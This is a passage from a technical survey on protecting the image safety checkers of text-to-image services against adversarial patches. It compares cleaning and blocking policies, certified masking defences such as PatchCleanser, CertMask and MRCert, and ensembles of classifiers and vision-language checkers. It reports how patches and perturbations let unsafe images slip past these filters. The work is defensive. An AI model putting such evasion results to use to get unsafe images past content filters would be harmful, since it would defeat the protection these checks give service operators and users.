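An older method shows how large this effect can be. It removes the area that most influences the classifier, on the assumption that this is the patch. When there is no patch, that area is usually the object being classified. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, accuracy with this method was 67.7% on pictures with a 2% patch but only 52.8% on unattacked ones. In an explicit picture without a patch, the method would presumably remove the explicit part.

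Suppose a service generates 1,000 unsafe pictures, ten of which carry a patch, and that its checker catches 90% of the other 990, or 891. If the operator checks only cleaned pictures, and cleaning removes the unsafe content from 5% of those 891, the checker misses about 45 pictures it used to catch and gains at most ten patched ones.

### Blocking on detection, or cleaning and checking again

The operator can avoid most of those misses by checking the picture before and after cleaning and blocking it if either version looks unsafe. An unsafe picture without a patch then fails the first check, whatever the cleaning removes. *SpaNN* describes a version of Jedi that reports an attack whenever cleaning changes the verdict. If the checker has only two verdicts, blocking pictures whose verdict changes, as well as those that already look unsafe, is the same as blocking a picture if either version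 looks unsafe.

A simpler policy is to block every picture in which the defence finds a patch. The cleaning then doesn't have to work, but every false alarm becomes a wrongful block. *Jujutsu* (2021) is one of the few studies to report how often false alarms happen. It finds universal patches by looking at the areas that most influence a classifier, then masks them. In a test on ordinary photographs, with patches covering 7% of each image, it detected over 97% of the attacked pictures and classified over 80% correctly after masking. Its false positive rate was 0.67%.

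The two policies would block very different numbers of benign pictures. In the hypothetical service, the checker already blocks 1.24% of the 99,000 benign pictures, leaving 97,772. The table shows how many of these each policy would block. The 5% false alarm rate is invented, and so is the 2% share of pictures with false alarms that look unsafe after cleaning. The last column assumes that the defence catches all ten patched pictures.

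| False alarm rate | Policy | Additional benign pictures blocked | Per patched picture caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Block on detection | 4,889 | 489 |
| 5% | Clean and check again | 98 | 10 |
| 0.67% | Block on detection | 655 | 66 |
| 0.67% | Clean and check again | 13 | 1 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, cleaning and checking again is worthwhile at either rate, and blocking on detection is not. The advantage remains even if the second check catches only eight of the ten patched pictures, because wrongful blocks per catch then rise to only about 12 at a 5% false alarm rate. It would disappear if cleaning made many benign pictures look unsafe, so an operator should measure how often that happens before relying on the second check.

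Blocking an image whenever a patch is detected makes more sense where the patch has no innocent explanation, for instance if the defence recognises one particular pattern already in circulation. In general use, this would probably block too many pictures of posters, gardens and patterned clothes.

Neither policy helps when the defence fails to find the patch. Systematic masking can avoid this problem by covering each part of the picture in turn, and it has a proven guarantee.

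## PatchCleanser and its successors: masking with a proven guarantee

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turned systematic masking into a certified defence. For some images, it provably guarantees that no single patch up to a chosen size will change the classifier's verdict, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. It works with any image classifier, so in principle an operator could add it to an existing safety checker. But the published tests all use classifiers of ordinary objects or traffic signs.

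### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser uses a set of square masks, placed so that any patch of the assumed size lies entirely under at least one of them. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step s from one mask to the next and the width m of each mask are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The main tests used pictures 224 pixels wide and six positions along each side, which gives 36 masks. A patch that covers 2% of such a picture is 32 pixels wide. The masks then move 33 pixels at a time and are 64 pixels wide, so each hides about 8% of the picture.

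The defence classifies a picture in four steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 masked views. If they all get the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each view whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If all the two-mask views made from one such view get the same label as that view, return this label.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

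The guarantee holds for a picture x with the correct label y if the classifier F is right under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁

x ⊙ m is the picture with mask m applied. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely. The view under that mask is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so its label is correct. The views therefore can't all agree on a wrong label in step 1.

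A wrong label can't pass step 3 either, because one of the second masks always covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes step 3, since every two-mask view that includes the covering mask is free of the patch. If the correct label is in the majority, step 4 returns it.

Checking the condition requires the true label, so researchers use labelled test images and report the share that meet it, called certified accuracy. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, PatchCleanser's best version certified 62.1% of images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it certified 96.4%. A safety checker has only two verdicts, so ImageNette may be the better guide to how PatchCleanser would perform on one.

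Certified accuracy holds however hard the attacker tries, whereas stronger attacks undermined many of the cleaning methods. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, a stronger attack lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy from 77.2% to 69.9%. No patch of the assumed size can lower it below 63.6%, the certified accuracy on those images.

### When one mask hides the evidence

The guarantee requires the classifier to recognise a picture with any part hidden. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally higher for images with larger objects, since a mask can cover a small object entirely.

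This weakness nearly disabled the defence on traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of the signs, but each of the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%, because it hid the symbol that distinguishes the signs. A limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80 when the digits are hidden, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

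The remedy was to train the classifier on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. The defence itself stayed the same, so its guarantee still held.

| Classifier and training | Accuracy with defence, no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with defence, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
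| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Clean accuracy with the defence fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Without mask-aware training, accuracy under attack was slightly lower with the defence than without it (72.8% against 76.1% for the small network). The results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per classifier, and the attack targeted the undefended model. The choice of target affects only the final column, since certified accuracy covers every possible patch of the assumed size.

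*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) shows that training on partly hidden pictures also improves PatchCleanser on natural photographs.

If the explicit part of a picture is small, a mask can hide it, just as a mask can hide the number on a speed-limit sign. Suppose a patch in the background makes the checker pass such a picture, and masking the patch restores the verdict "unsafe". PatchCleanser accepts that verdict only if it stays the same under every second mask. A second mask over the explicit part would change the verdict to "safe", so PatchCleanser would discard the "unsafe" verdict and might return the majority verdict, which is also "safe".

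Copying the traffic sign training would be risky. It teaches the classifier to identify a sign from whatever else is visible when the symbol is hidden. A checker that learned to call a picture unsafe with the explicit part hidden would have to rely on bare shoulders, beds or beaches, and it would probably block many more benign images.

### One round of masking, and certificates for incoming pictures

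*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops PatchCleanser's second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that every possible patch is covered by at least k of them, with k = 6 in the main tests. If all the masked views get the same label, CertMask returns it. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with a certified accuracy of 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

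The published theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the vote then returns the correct label. With only two possible verdicts, the vote can return the wrong one. Suppose exactly six views hide the patch and the checker flags all six. If it also flags one view where the patch is visible, "unsafe" has seven votes instead of six, and the majority verdict of "safe" wins. The 75.5% figure is therefore hard to accept as a guarantee, at least for a safety checker.

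CertMask may not save computation either. Lyu and colleagues count one round of masking instead of two, but publish neither run times nor the number of masks. Their formula, applied to the settings for a 2% patch, gives 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 masked views when the predictions on them all agree, and at most 666 when they don't (36 single masks plus 630 pairs).

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation. PatchCleanser's certificate describes clean test images, but an operator wants to know whether to trust the verdict on an incoming picture that may already carry a patch. *MRCert* shows that PatchCleanser's check can't tell them this. The check requires the label to stay the same under every pair of masks. If a patch has changed the label of a picture that was certifiable when clean, the mask over the patch changes it back, so the check fails.

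MRCert uses up to four masks at once:

1. If the unmasked picture keeps its label under every pair of masks, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask after which no two further masks change the label, and return the label under that mask.
3. If there is none, look for a pair of masks after which no two further masks change the label, and return the label under that pair.
4. If this fails too, return the original label.

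A label from step 1 is certified if it also survives every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 is certified if some single mask gives a label that no three further masks can change. Zhou and colleagues prove that a certified label is the one the defence would return for the picture without the patch, if the picture has at most one patch of the assumed size.

One test used 500 ImageNet images, each attacked with a patch 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the picture. Among the images whose label the attack had changed, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a faster method related to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With a 32-pixel patch, MRCert's share fell to 24.8%.

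The certificate has a price on ordinary pictures. With the 32-pixel patch, MRCert certified 39.5% of benign ImageNet images and PatchCURE 53.4%, at almost the same clean accuracy. (Benign here means unpatched.)

For a safety checker, a certified verdict of "safe" would mean that no patch had caused it, but the picture could still be unsafe, since the checker may miss unsafe content even without a patch. A missing certificate is also weak evidence that a picture is patched or unsafe. Even on ImageNette, with a 16-pixel patch, MRCert failed to give 4.3% of unpatched images a correct, certified label, so an operator who blocked every uncertified picture could block up to about that share of benign traffic.

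### A one-sided rule for safety checkers

PatchCleanser has to recover the correct label out of as many as a thousand. A safety checker has a narrower task against a background patch, because the attacker wants only one result, "safe". This suggests a simpler rule that blocks a picture if the checker flags any masked view of it. The masks are chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. No published study appears to have tested this rule on a safety checker, so what follows is a derivation.

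Let x be an unsafe picture without a patch, x′ the same picture with one, and m a mask that covers the patch. The two pictures differ only under the mask, so

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

The checker must give both views the same verdict. If it flags the view on the right, it also flags the view on the left, and the rule blocks x′ whatever the patch contains. The attacker can choose where to put the patch, so the rule certifies an unsafe picture if, for every possible patch position, the checker flags at least one view of the patch-free picture whose mask covers that position.

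A patch can influence the other views, but it can't undo the block. With 36 masks, an operator therefore has to check at most 36 one-mask views of each unsafe test image, compared with 666 views for PatchCleanser's condition.

The rule suits background patches especially well. A mask over the explicit part of a picture may produce the verdict "safe", but only the masks that could cover the patch matter, and the patch lies elsewhere. With the dimensions above, a mask extends at most 32 pixels beyond the patch it covers. If the patch is at least that far from the unsafe content, every covering mask leaves the content fully visible. If it is closer, the mask may hide a strip of the content up to 32 pixels wide.

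Masking-based detectors use nearly the same rule. Zhou and colleagues describe one that warns if any one-mask view gets a different label from the unmasked picture. If the system also blocks everything the checker already flags, this is the one-sided rule with the unmasked picture added as another view.

Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an earlier method of this kind. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, because detecting an attack is easier than recovering the right label, but certifying that many lowered its accuracy on unattacked images. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified accuracy was only about 60%, much like PatchCleanser's.

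Stable Diffusion's checker complicates this only slightly, because it flags a view that matches any of its 17 concepts. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that can give one picture several labels, but a rule that uses only the final verdict does not require that extension.

The guarantee has three limits that follow from the derivation:

- It covers only unsafe pictures that the checker would flag with a mask in place. Masking offers no guarantee for the many sexual images that Stable Diffusion's checker misses even without a patch.
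- It protects in one direction. Someone who wants the checker to block a benign picture needs a patch that triggers just one view, whereas PatchCleanser's guarantee covers changes in either direction.
- It assumes that the patch has changed nothing outside its own area. In inpainting, the lossy re-encoding could leave faint traces of the patch in the surrounding pixels. The covering view would then be nearly free of the patch, and the proof would no longer strictly apply.

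### What the rule costs in benign images

Each masked view gives the checker another chance to flag a benign picture. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of benign images in each of the 36 views. If it always flags the same images, the rule blocks 1% of them. If it flags different images in every view, the rule blocks 36%. If errors in different views are independent, the share is

1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30%

The true figure is probably well below 30%, since two views of one picture share most of their pixels and tend to get similar scores. PatchCleanser's small loss of clean accuracy can't be used to estimate it, because a stray label in PatchCleanser must pass a second round of masking before it changes the result, while under the one-sided rule a single stray flag blocks the picture.

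An operator can bring the false positive rate back down by setting the threshold on the highest score over all views. For a picture x and masks m₁ to m₃₆, let

T(x) = max over i of score(x ⊙ mᵢ)

The operator computes T for a large sample of benign images and picks the threshold that only 1% of them exceed. The false positive rate then returns to 1%, regardless of how the views are correlated. But the new threshold is higher than the old one, and a patched unsafe image may have only one view that the patch doesn't affect. That view's score has to exceed a threshold chosen for the highest of 36 scores.

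The table illustrates the trade-off under three assumptions. Scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for benign and unsafe images. At its old threshold, the checker flags 1% of benign images and misses 10% of unsafe ones in any single view. For patched images, exactly one view covers the patch and all the others look safe, which is the worst case.

| Correlation between views | Benign images blocked at old threshold | Increase that restores 1%, in standard deviations | Patched unsafe images missed at old threshold | Patched unsafe images missed at new threshold |
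|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical scores) | 1% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1.7% | 0.2 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | 0.6 | 10% | 24% |
| 0 (independent) | 30% | 1.1 | 10% | 44% |

Even 44% would be far better than the 95% to 98% of pictures with a background patch that evaded the undefended checker in *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*. The outcome depends mostly on the correlation, which nobody has measured for a real safety checker. An operator could estimate it in an afternoon by masking a few thousand benign pictures.

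Raising the threshold may also make the checker miss more unsafe pictures without a patch. Their highest score also comes from 36 views, so masking may raise it enough to offset the stricter threshold. If masking doesn't raise it at all, the checker would miss 24% of these pictures instead of 10%, at a correlation of 0.9. On a service with 990 of them and ten patched ones, the checker would catch seven or eight of the patched pictures but miss about 139 more of the unpatched ones.

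Using two thresholds avoids that risk. The operator keeps the old threshold for the unmasked picture and applies the stricter one only to the masked views, so the checker still blocks everything it blocked before. If each check alone flags 1% of benign images, the two together flag between 1% and 2%.

In the hypothetical service with 99,000 benign images, this blocks at most 990 more of them. If it catches 7.6 of the ten patched pictures, as a correlation of 0.9 implies, it blocks at most 130 more benign images per catch. Keeping the old threshold for all views would block about 3,200 more benign images and catch nine patched pictures, or about 350 benign images per catch. If the masked views also caught most of the ordinary misses, that ratio could fall to about 36.

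All these figures exceed 20 false positives per miss, the earlier example of an acceptable trade. However, 130 is an upper limit, and the actual figure would be lower if the unmasked picture and its views were highly correlated.

### Larger patches, several patches and computing time

The guarantee covers only patches up to the size the operator designed the masks for. If a patch is larger, no mask covers it completely, so every view contains some of it. The rule may still block the picture, but there is no proof that it will.

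Designing for a larger patch requires larger masks. The table combines PatchCleanser's published ImageNet results with mask sizes calculated from its formula. Every row uses 36 masks.

| Patch width | Share of picture | Mask width | Share hidden by each mask | PatchCleanser's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 8% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 16% | 46.1% |
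| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 34% | 20.5% |

PatchCleanser's clean accuracy stayed above 80% even in the last row, so overestimating the patch mainly reduces the number of images it can certify. Overestimating might do more harm under the one-sided rule, because larger masks change each view more, which should make scores less alike and false positives more common. Larger masks are also more likely to hide unsafe content next to a patch.

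The defense also depends on the patch's shape. A square mask designed for a 2% patch can't cover a thin strip along the whole edge of a picture, even if the strip has a smaller area. Xiang and colleagues showed that masks of six different shapes can cover every rectangle that takes up at most 1% of the picture. With those masks, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares alone. A pattern that surrounds the subject would need a frame-shaped mask.

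If the attacker uses two patches, the views must include every pair of masks, so that one pair covers both patches. The one-sided rule would then need 666 views per image. With a 1% false positive rate per view and independent errors, it would block 99.9% of benign images, so the operator would have to raise the threshold further. PatchCleanser's classifier must stay correct with four masks on the image at once. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of ImageNet images against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither of their two comparison defences could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger.

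The number of masks also determines the computing time. Xiang and colleagues measured 16.7 milliseconds for one run of their best classifier and up to 672 milliseconds per picture with PatchCleanser, on one graphics card and without batching. The table uses the time for one run to calculate how long the one-sided rule takes for a 2% patch. The row with 196 masks uses CertMask's layout, which covers each possible patch once.

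| Masks | Mask width | Share hidden by each mask | Benign images blocked if errors are independent | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 pixels | 33% | 4% | 0.07 seconds |
| 36 | 64 pixels | 8% | 30% | 0.6 seconds |
| 196 | 48 pixels | 5% | 86% | 3.3 seconds |

Checking 100,000 pictures with 36 masks would take about 17 hours, compared with 28 minutes for the checker alone. Running the masked views in parallel would shorten this. Stopping at the first flagged view would help little, since most pictures are benign and need all 36 checks.

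Using four masks takes little compute and gives the checker few chances to make a mistake, but each mask hides a third of the picture. PatchCleanser's fastest setting, also with four masks, certified only 44.3% of ImageNet images. Four masks might do better against background patches if the unsafe content is compact and far from the patch.

MRCert is slower. Certifying the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

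### Masks that look like censorship bars

Websites and newspapers also use black squares to censor nudity. A checker trained on pictures from the web might associate these squares with explicit content, so it could mistake a harmless photograph with a mask across a swimsuit for a censored nude. The false positive rate would then be higher on masked views than on unmasked pictures, and the calculations above would start from a rate above 1%.

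Stable Diffusion's checker may be particularly prone to this because one of its concepts is "uncensored". CLIP may well place a picture with a black bar near the word "censored", and it often represents a word and its opposite similarly because they appear in similar captions. This is speculation, and nobody appears to have measured it.

If black squares also raise the scores of unsafe pictures, they make patched pictures easier to catch. But they are better than simply lowering the threshold only if they raise unsafe scores more than benign ones.

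Xiang and colleagues mention a related problem with classifiers whose task is to recognise masks. They suggest using coloured masks and training the classifier to tell them from real ones, but did not test this. An operator could try grey, coloured or patterned squares on benign photographs, including beach and medical pictures, and keep the kind that causes the fewest false positives.

The guarantee holds for any filling that doesn't depend on the pixels under the mask, such as a fixed colour or a filling computed only from unmasked pixels. It doesn't hold if the masked area is blurred instead, because the blurred pixels still depend on the patch.

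Training the checker on masked pictures could reduce the problem further. Benign pictures would be masked in every position and labelled safe, while masks on unsafe pictures would always leave the unsafe content visible. As with patch training, both kinds should be masked equally often, so that the checker doesn't learn to treat masks as a sign of unsafe content.

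## Using several checkers, including vision-language models

Besides showing one checker many masked versions of a picture, an operator can show the same picture to several checkers. A patch made for one checker tends to work less well on others, so a second checker may catch it, especially one that works differently from the first. The second checker could be a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written instruction and answers in words. However, every added checker makes its own mistakes on benign images.

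### Eight checkers on the same images

In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues compared eight checkers on 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images, some from the web and some AI-generated. The unsafe images fall into 11 categories. Three of the researchers labelled the images, with only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Five of the checkers are conventional classifiers: Stable Diffusion's checker, LAION's detector, Q16, MultiHeaded and NudeNet. The other three are vision-language models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues asked each of these three models the question in three different wordings and took the majority answer. They counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

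The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). A dash means the checker doesn't cover the category.

| Checker | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.426 | – | 0.292 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| LAION detector | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – | – |
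| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.210 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.590 | 0.423 |

On sexual images, GPT-4V was only a little better than Stable Diffusion's checker, and the two open vision-language models were no better. The main advantage of vision-language models is that they cover more categories. GPT-4V was slow and expensive, at about 50 minutes and $20 per 1,000 images.

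F1 doesn't show the false positive rate, which Qu and colleagues report only for the hateful category. In that category, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%.

### How the checkers held up under attack

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that a checker had classified correctly, altered them, and counted how many verdicts stayed correct. They did this three times for each checker. The alterations were random noise and three adversarial attacks. All four changed each pixel by at most 1% of the colour range, and none was a patch. The attacks needed access to the checker's internals, so the test excluded GPT-4V, which is closed.

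The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed correct, averaged over all four alterations and then for PGD alone. PGD is an attack that improves its perturbation over up to 100 steps.

| Checker | Average, real images | Average, AI-generated images | PGD, real images | PGD, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.9% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 41.3% | 35.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
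| Q16 | 41.7% | 35.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| MultiHeaded | 50.7% | 40.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LAION detector | 50.7% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 56.3% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA | 72.5% | 66.6% | 71.2% | 58.7% |

The conventional checkers kept almost none of their verdicts under PGD. Their averages make them look much more robust than that because they also include random noise, which changed very few verdicts.

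The vision-language models did far better, but part of their lead may come from how the checkers were tested. An attack on a conventional checker only has to push a score across a threshold, while an attack on a vision-language model has to change a written answer, which may take more than 100 steps. The ranking also depends on the attack. Under DeepFool, another of the three attacks, the LAION detector kept 42.3% of its verdicts on real images, while InstructBLIP kept only 16.3%.

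Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their dataset to create PerspectiveVision. On the remaining images it reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. It kept 95.2% of its correct verdicts on average in the robustness test, and 91.2% on AI-generated images from another dataset. Its lowest result under any single attack was 88.4%, although its training included no attacked images.

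On five outside datasets, the published average F1 was 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the five individual scores average 0.815 and 0.789. These scores are a poor measure of false positives because three of the datasets appear to contain only unsafe images, so a checker that blocked everything would get a perfect score on them. On SMID, which contains both safe and unsafe images, PerspectiveVision scored 0.557.

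### Checkers from 2024 to 2026

Newer vision-language checkers are smaller models trained for moderation, and they take the operator's policy as part of the instruction. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) has nine editable categories, and its smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per image. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* covers sexual, violent and dangerous content and returns a score, so an operator can set a threshold. *Protect* (2025) describes Meta's Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter classifier that accepts text and several images at once.

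Google's report *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives more information about false positives than most. Its sexual-content test used about 500 generated images, 39% of them unsafe, so readers can calculate false positive rates from its precision and recall figures. For violence, the report gives the false positive rate directly, measured on UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled under its own policy.

| Checker | Sexual content: false positive rate (calculated) | Sexual content: miss rate | Violence: false positive rate |
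|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 8% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3, without moderation training | 16% | 12.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 2.3% | 37.5% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 31% | 1.1% | 59.9% |

The comparison favored ShieldGemma 2, since Google wrote the policy and chose the best thresholds for its own two models. The test images were also harder to classify than those in ordinary traffic. Still, a general model with a simple instruction can block many permitted pictures.

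ShieldGemma 2 does worse in other tests. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, report F1 scores on UnsafeBench of 0.071 for Llama Guard 4, 0.473 for ShieldGemma 2 and 0.641 for their own model. UnsafeBench has many categories that ShieldGemma 2 was never trained on. But ShieldGemma 2 also scored only 0.729 on sexual images in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), compared with 0.785 for Stable Diffusion's much older checker and 0.890 for the paper's own SafeGuard-VL.

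Much of this disagreement comes from differences between policies. Piao and colleagues labelled one set of images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. A checker that applies the policy it was trained on instead of the operator's will therefore cause false positives, however well it recognises what is in the picture. Song and colleagues tested this with images whose correct verdict depends on the policy. ShieldGemma 2 was right 50.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.8%, and people 89%.

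Very low published false positive rates need checking too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses a study that reports rates of 0.0% to 0.4% for multimodal checkers on unattacked images. That study first removed the benign images that the checker flagged, so its rates don't measure how often the checker blocks harmless images in use.

Misses also remain common. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the synthetic nude and sexual images they were tested on.

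None of these results for newer checkers involves a patch or a small perturbation.

### Three ways to combine verdicts

Let f₁ and f₂ be the false positive rates of two checkers, and f₁₂ the share of benign images that both wrongly flag. Let m₁, m₂ and m₁₂ be the corresponding rates for missed unsafe images. For a majority vote, let f₃ and m₃ be the third checker's rates, and f₁₂₃ and m₁₂₃ the shares of benign and unsafe images, respectively, that all three get wrong.

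| Block the image if | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either checker flags it | f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂ | m₁₂ |
| Both checkers flag it | f₁₂ | m₁ + m₂ − m₁₂ |
| At least two of three flag it | f₁₂ + f₁₃ + f₂₃ − 2f₁₂₃ | m₁₂ + m₁₃ + m₂₃ − 2m₁₂₃ |

Croce and colleagues combined the LAION and FARE detectors by flagging an image if either detector flagged it. Under this rule, the combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two detectors' rates, f₁ + f₂. The combined miss rate is at most the lower of the two detectors' miss rates, m₁ and m₂, but it falls to m₁ × m₂ only if the detectors' errors are independent.

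For example, suppose checkers A, B and C each wrongly flag 2% of benign images and miss 10% of ordinary unsafe ones. A patch made for A gets past A 95% of the time, B 33% of the time and C 18% of the time, in line with the attack results described earlier. If all errors are independent, the rules give these rates:

| Block the image if | False positive rate | Ordinary unsafe images missed | Patched unsafe images missed |
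|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 2% | 10% | 95% |
| A or B flags it | 4.0% | 1% | 31% |
| A and B both flag it | 0.04% | 19% | 97% |
| At least two of A, B and C flag it | 0.12% | 2.8% | 43% |
| Any of A, B and C flags it | 5.9% | 0.1% | 6% |

In the earlier example of a service with 99,000 benign images, 990 ordinary unsafe ones and ten patched ones, adding B under the either-flags rule blocks about 1,940 more benign images and catches about 95 more unsafe ones, six of them patched. This blocks about 20 benign images for each additional unsafe image caught, so adding B just breaks even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive. Counting only patched images, it blocks about 305 benign images per catch.

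The majority vote blocks about 117 benign images instead of 1,980 and still catches 76 more unsafe ones than A alone. These gains depend almost entirely on the checkers' errors being independent, but real checkers make many of the same mistakes.

### Why checkers fail together

If two checkers have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁₂ = m² + ρm(1 − m)

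With m at 10%, both checkers miss 1% of unsafe images when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. The same formula applies to false positives. Under the either-flags rule, the extra catches and extra false positives from adding a second checker are therefore each 1 − ρ times what they would be if errors were independent. The worst second checker misses the same unsafe images as the first but wrongly blocks different benign ones.

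Checkers can fail together because they share an encoder. Four of the five conventional checkers in UnsafeBench use CLIP to encode the image, and so does LLaVA. If a patch distorts the embedding, every checker that relies on it receives the same distorted information. The checkers may use different versions of CLIP, but Huang and colleagues' universal patches worked on many CLIP encoders.

Checkers with different encoders can still miss the same kinds of images. Qu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's checker, the LAION detector and NudeNet all tended to miss AI-generated nudity in an artistic style or in a grid of smaller pictures. NudeNet doesn't use CLIP, but like the LAION detector, it was trained on real photographs.

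Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet under the either-flags rule, because Q16 covers most kinds of unsafe content and NudeNet covers nudity. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for this pair. The combination therefore mostly widens the range of content the system can block. NudeNet is still the only relevant checker for sexual images, so a patch that fools it would succeed.

A majority vote is especially vulnerable when checkers share an encoder. If two of three checkers use CLIP and a patch fools both, they outvote the third even if it flags the picture, whereas the either-flags rule would still block it. An attacker who knows all the checkers can also make one patch against the whole group, in which case the 33% and 18% in the example no longer apply. An operator should choose a second checker with a different encoder and different training data, preferably one that attackers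 can't download.

### Rejecting a picture when two models disagree

Disagreement between checkers can itself be a warning. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, built a defence called Multi-Shield on this idea. An ordinary classifier labels the picture, and CLIP separately compares the picture with a short description of every class, such as "Picture of a parrot". If h(x, i) is CLIP's similarity between picture x and the description of class i, and j is the classifier's label, the rejection score is

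R(x) = max over i of h(x, i) − h(x, j)

The score is zero if CLIP also ranks j first. If it is above zero, the two models disagree and Multi-Shield gives no label.

Villani and colleagues tested this on six collections of everyday images, with small perturbations of up to 8/255. Multi-Shield rejected or correctly labelled 88% to 99% of attacked images when the attack targeted only the classifier, but only 17% to 74% when it targeted both models. In the latter case, Multi-Shield added only about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 for classifiers that already had adversarial training.

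It also rejected clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on STL-10, a ten-class collection, and by 7.1 to 8.0 points on ImageNet. The total share of clean images rejected was probably higher, because these figures leave out images that the classifier had mislabelled. The hypothetical service would block about 600 more benign images at a rate of 0.6%, and about 7,900 more at 8.0%.

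A safety checker has only two verdicts, so also blocking pictures on which two checkers disagree is the same as the either-flags rule, as it was when one checker was run on a picture before and after cleaning. Two checkers have fewer ways to disagree when there are only two labels, so false positives may be closer to the STL-10 figure. But an attack may also be easier, because it only has to make both checkers output "safe", while on ImageNet it has to make both models output the same wrong label out of a thousand.

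### Cascades and human review

Running a strong model on every picture is expensive, so an operator can arrange checkers in a cascade. A cheap checker blocks pictures with high scores, passes those with low scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a stronger model or a person. If the cheap checker takes time t₁, the stronger one takes t₂, and a share q of pictures goes on to the second stage, the average time per picture is

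t = t₁ + q × t₂

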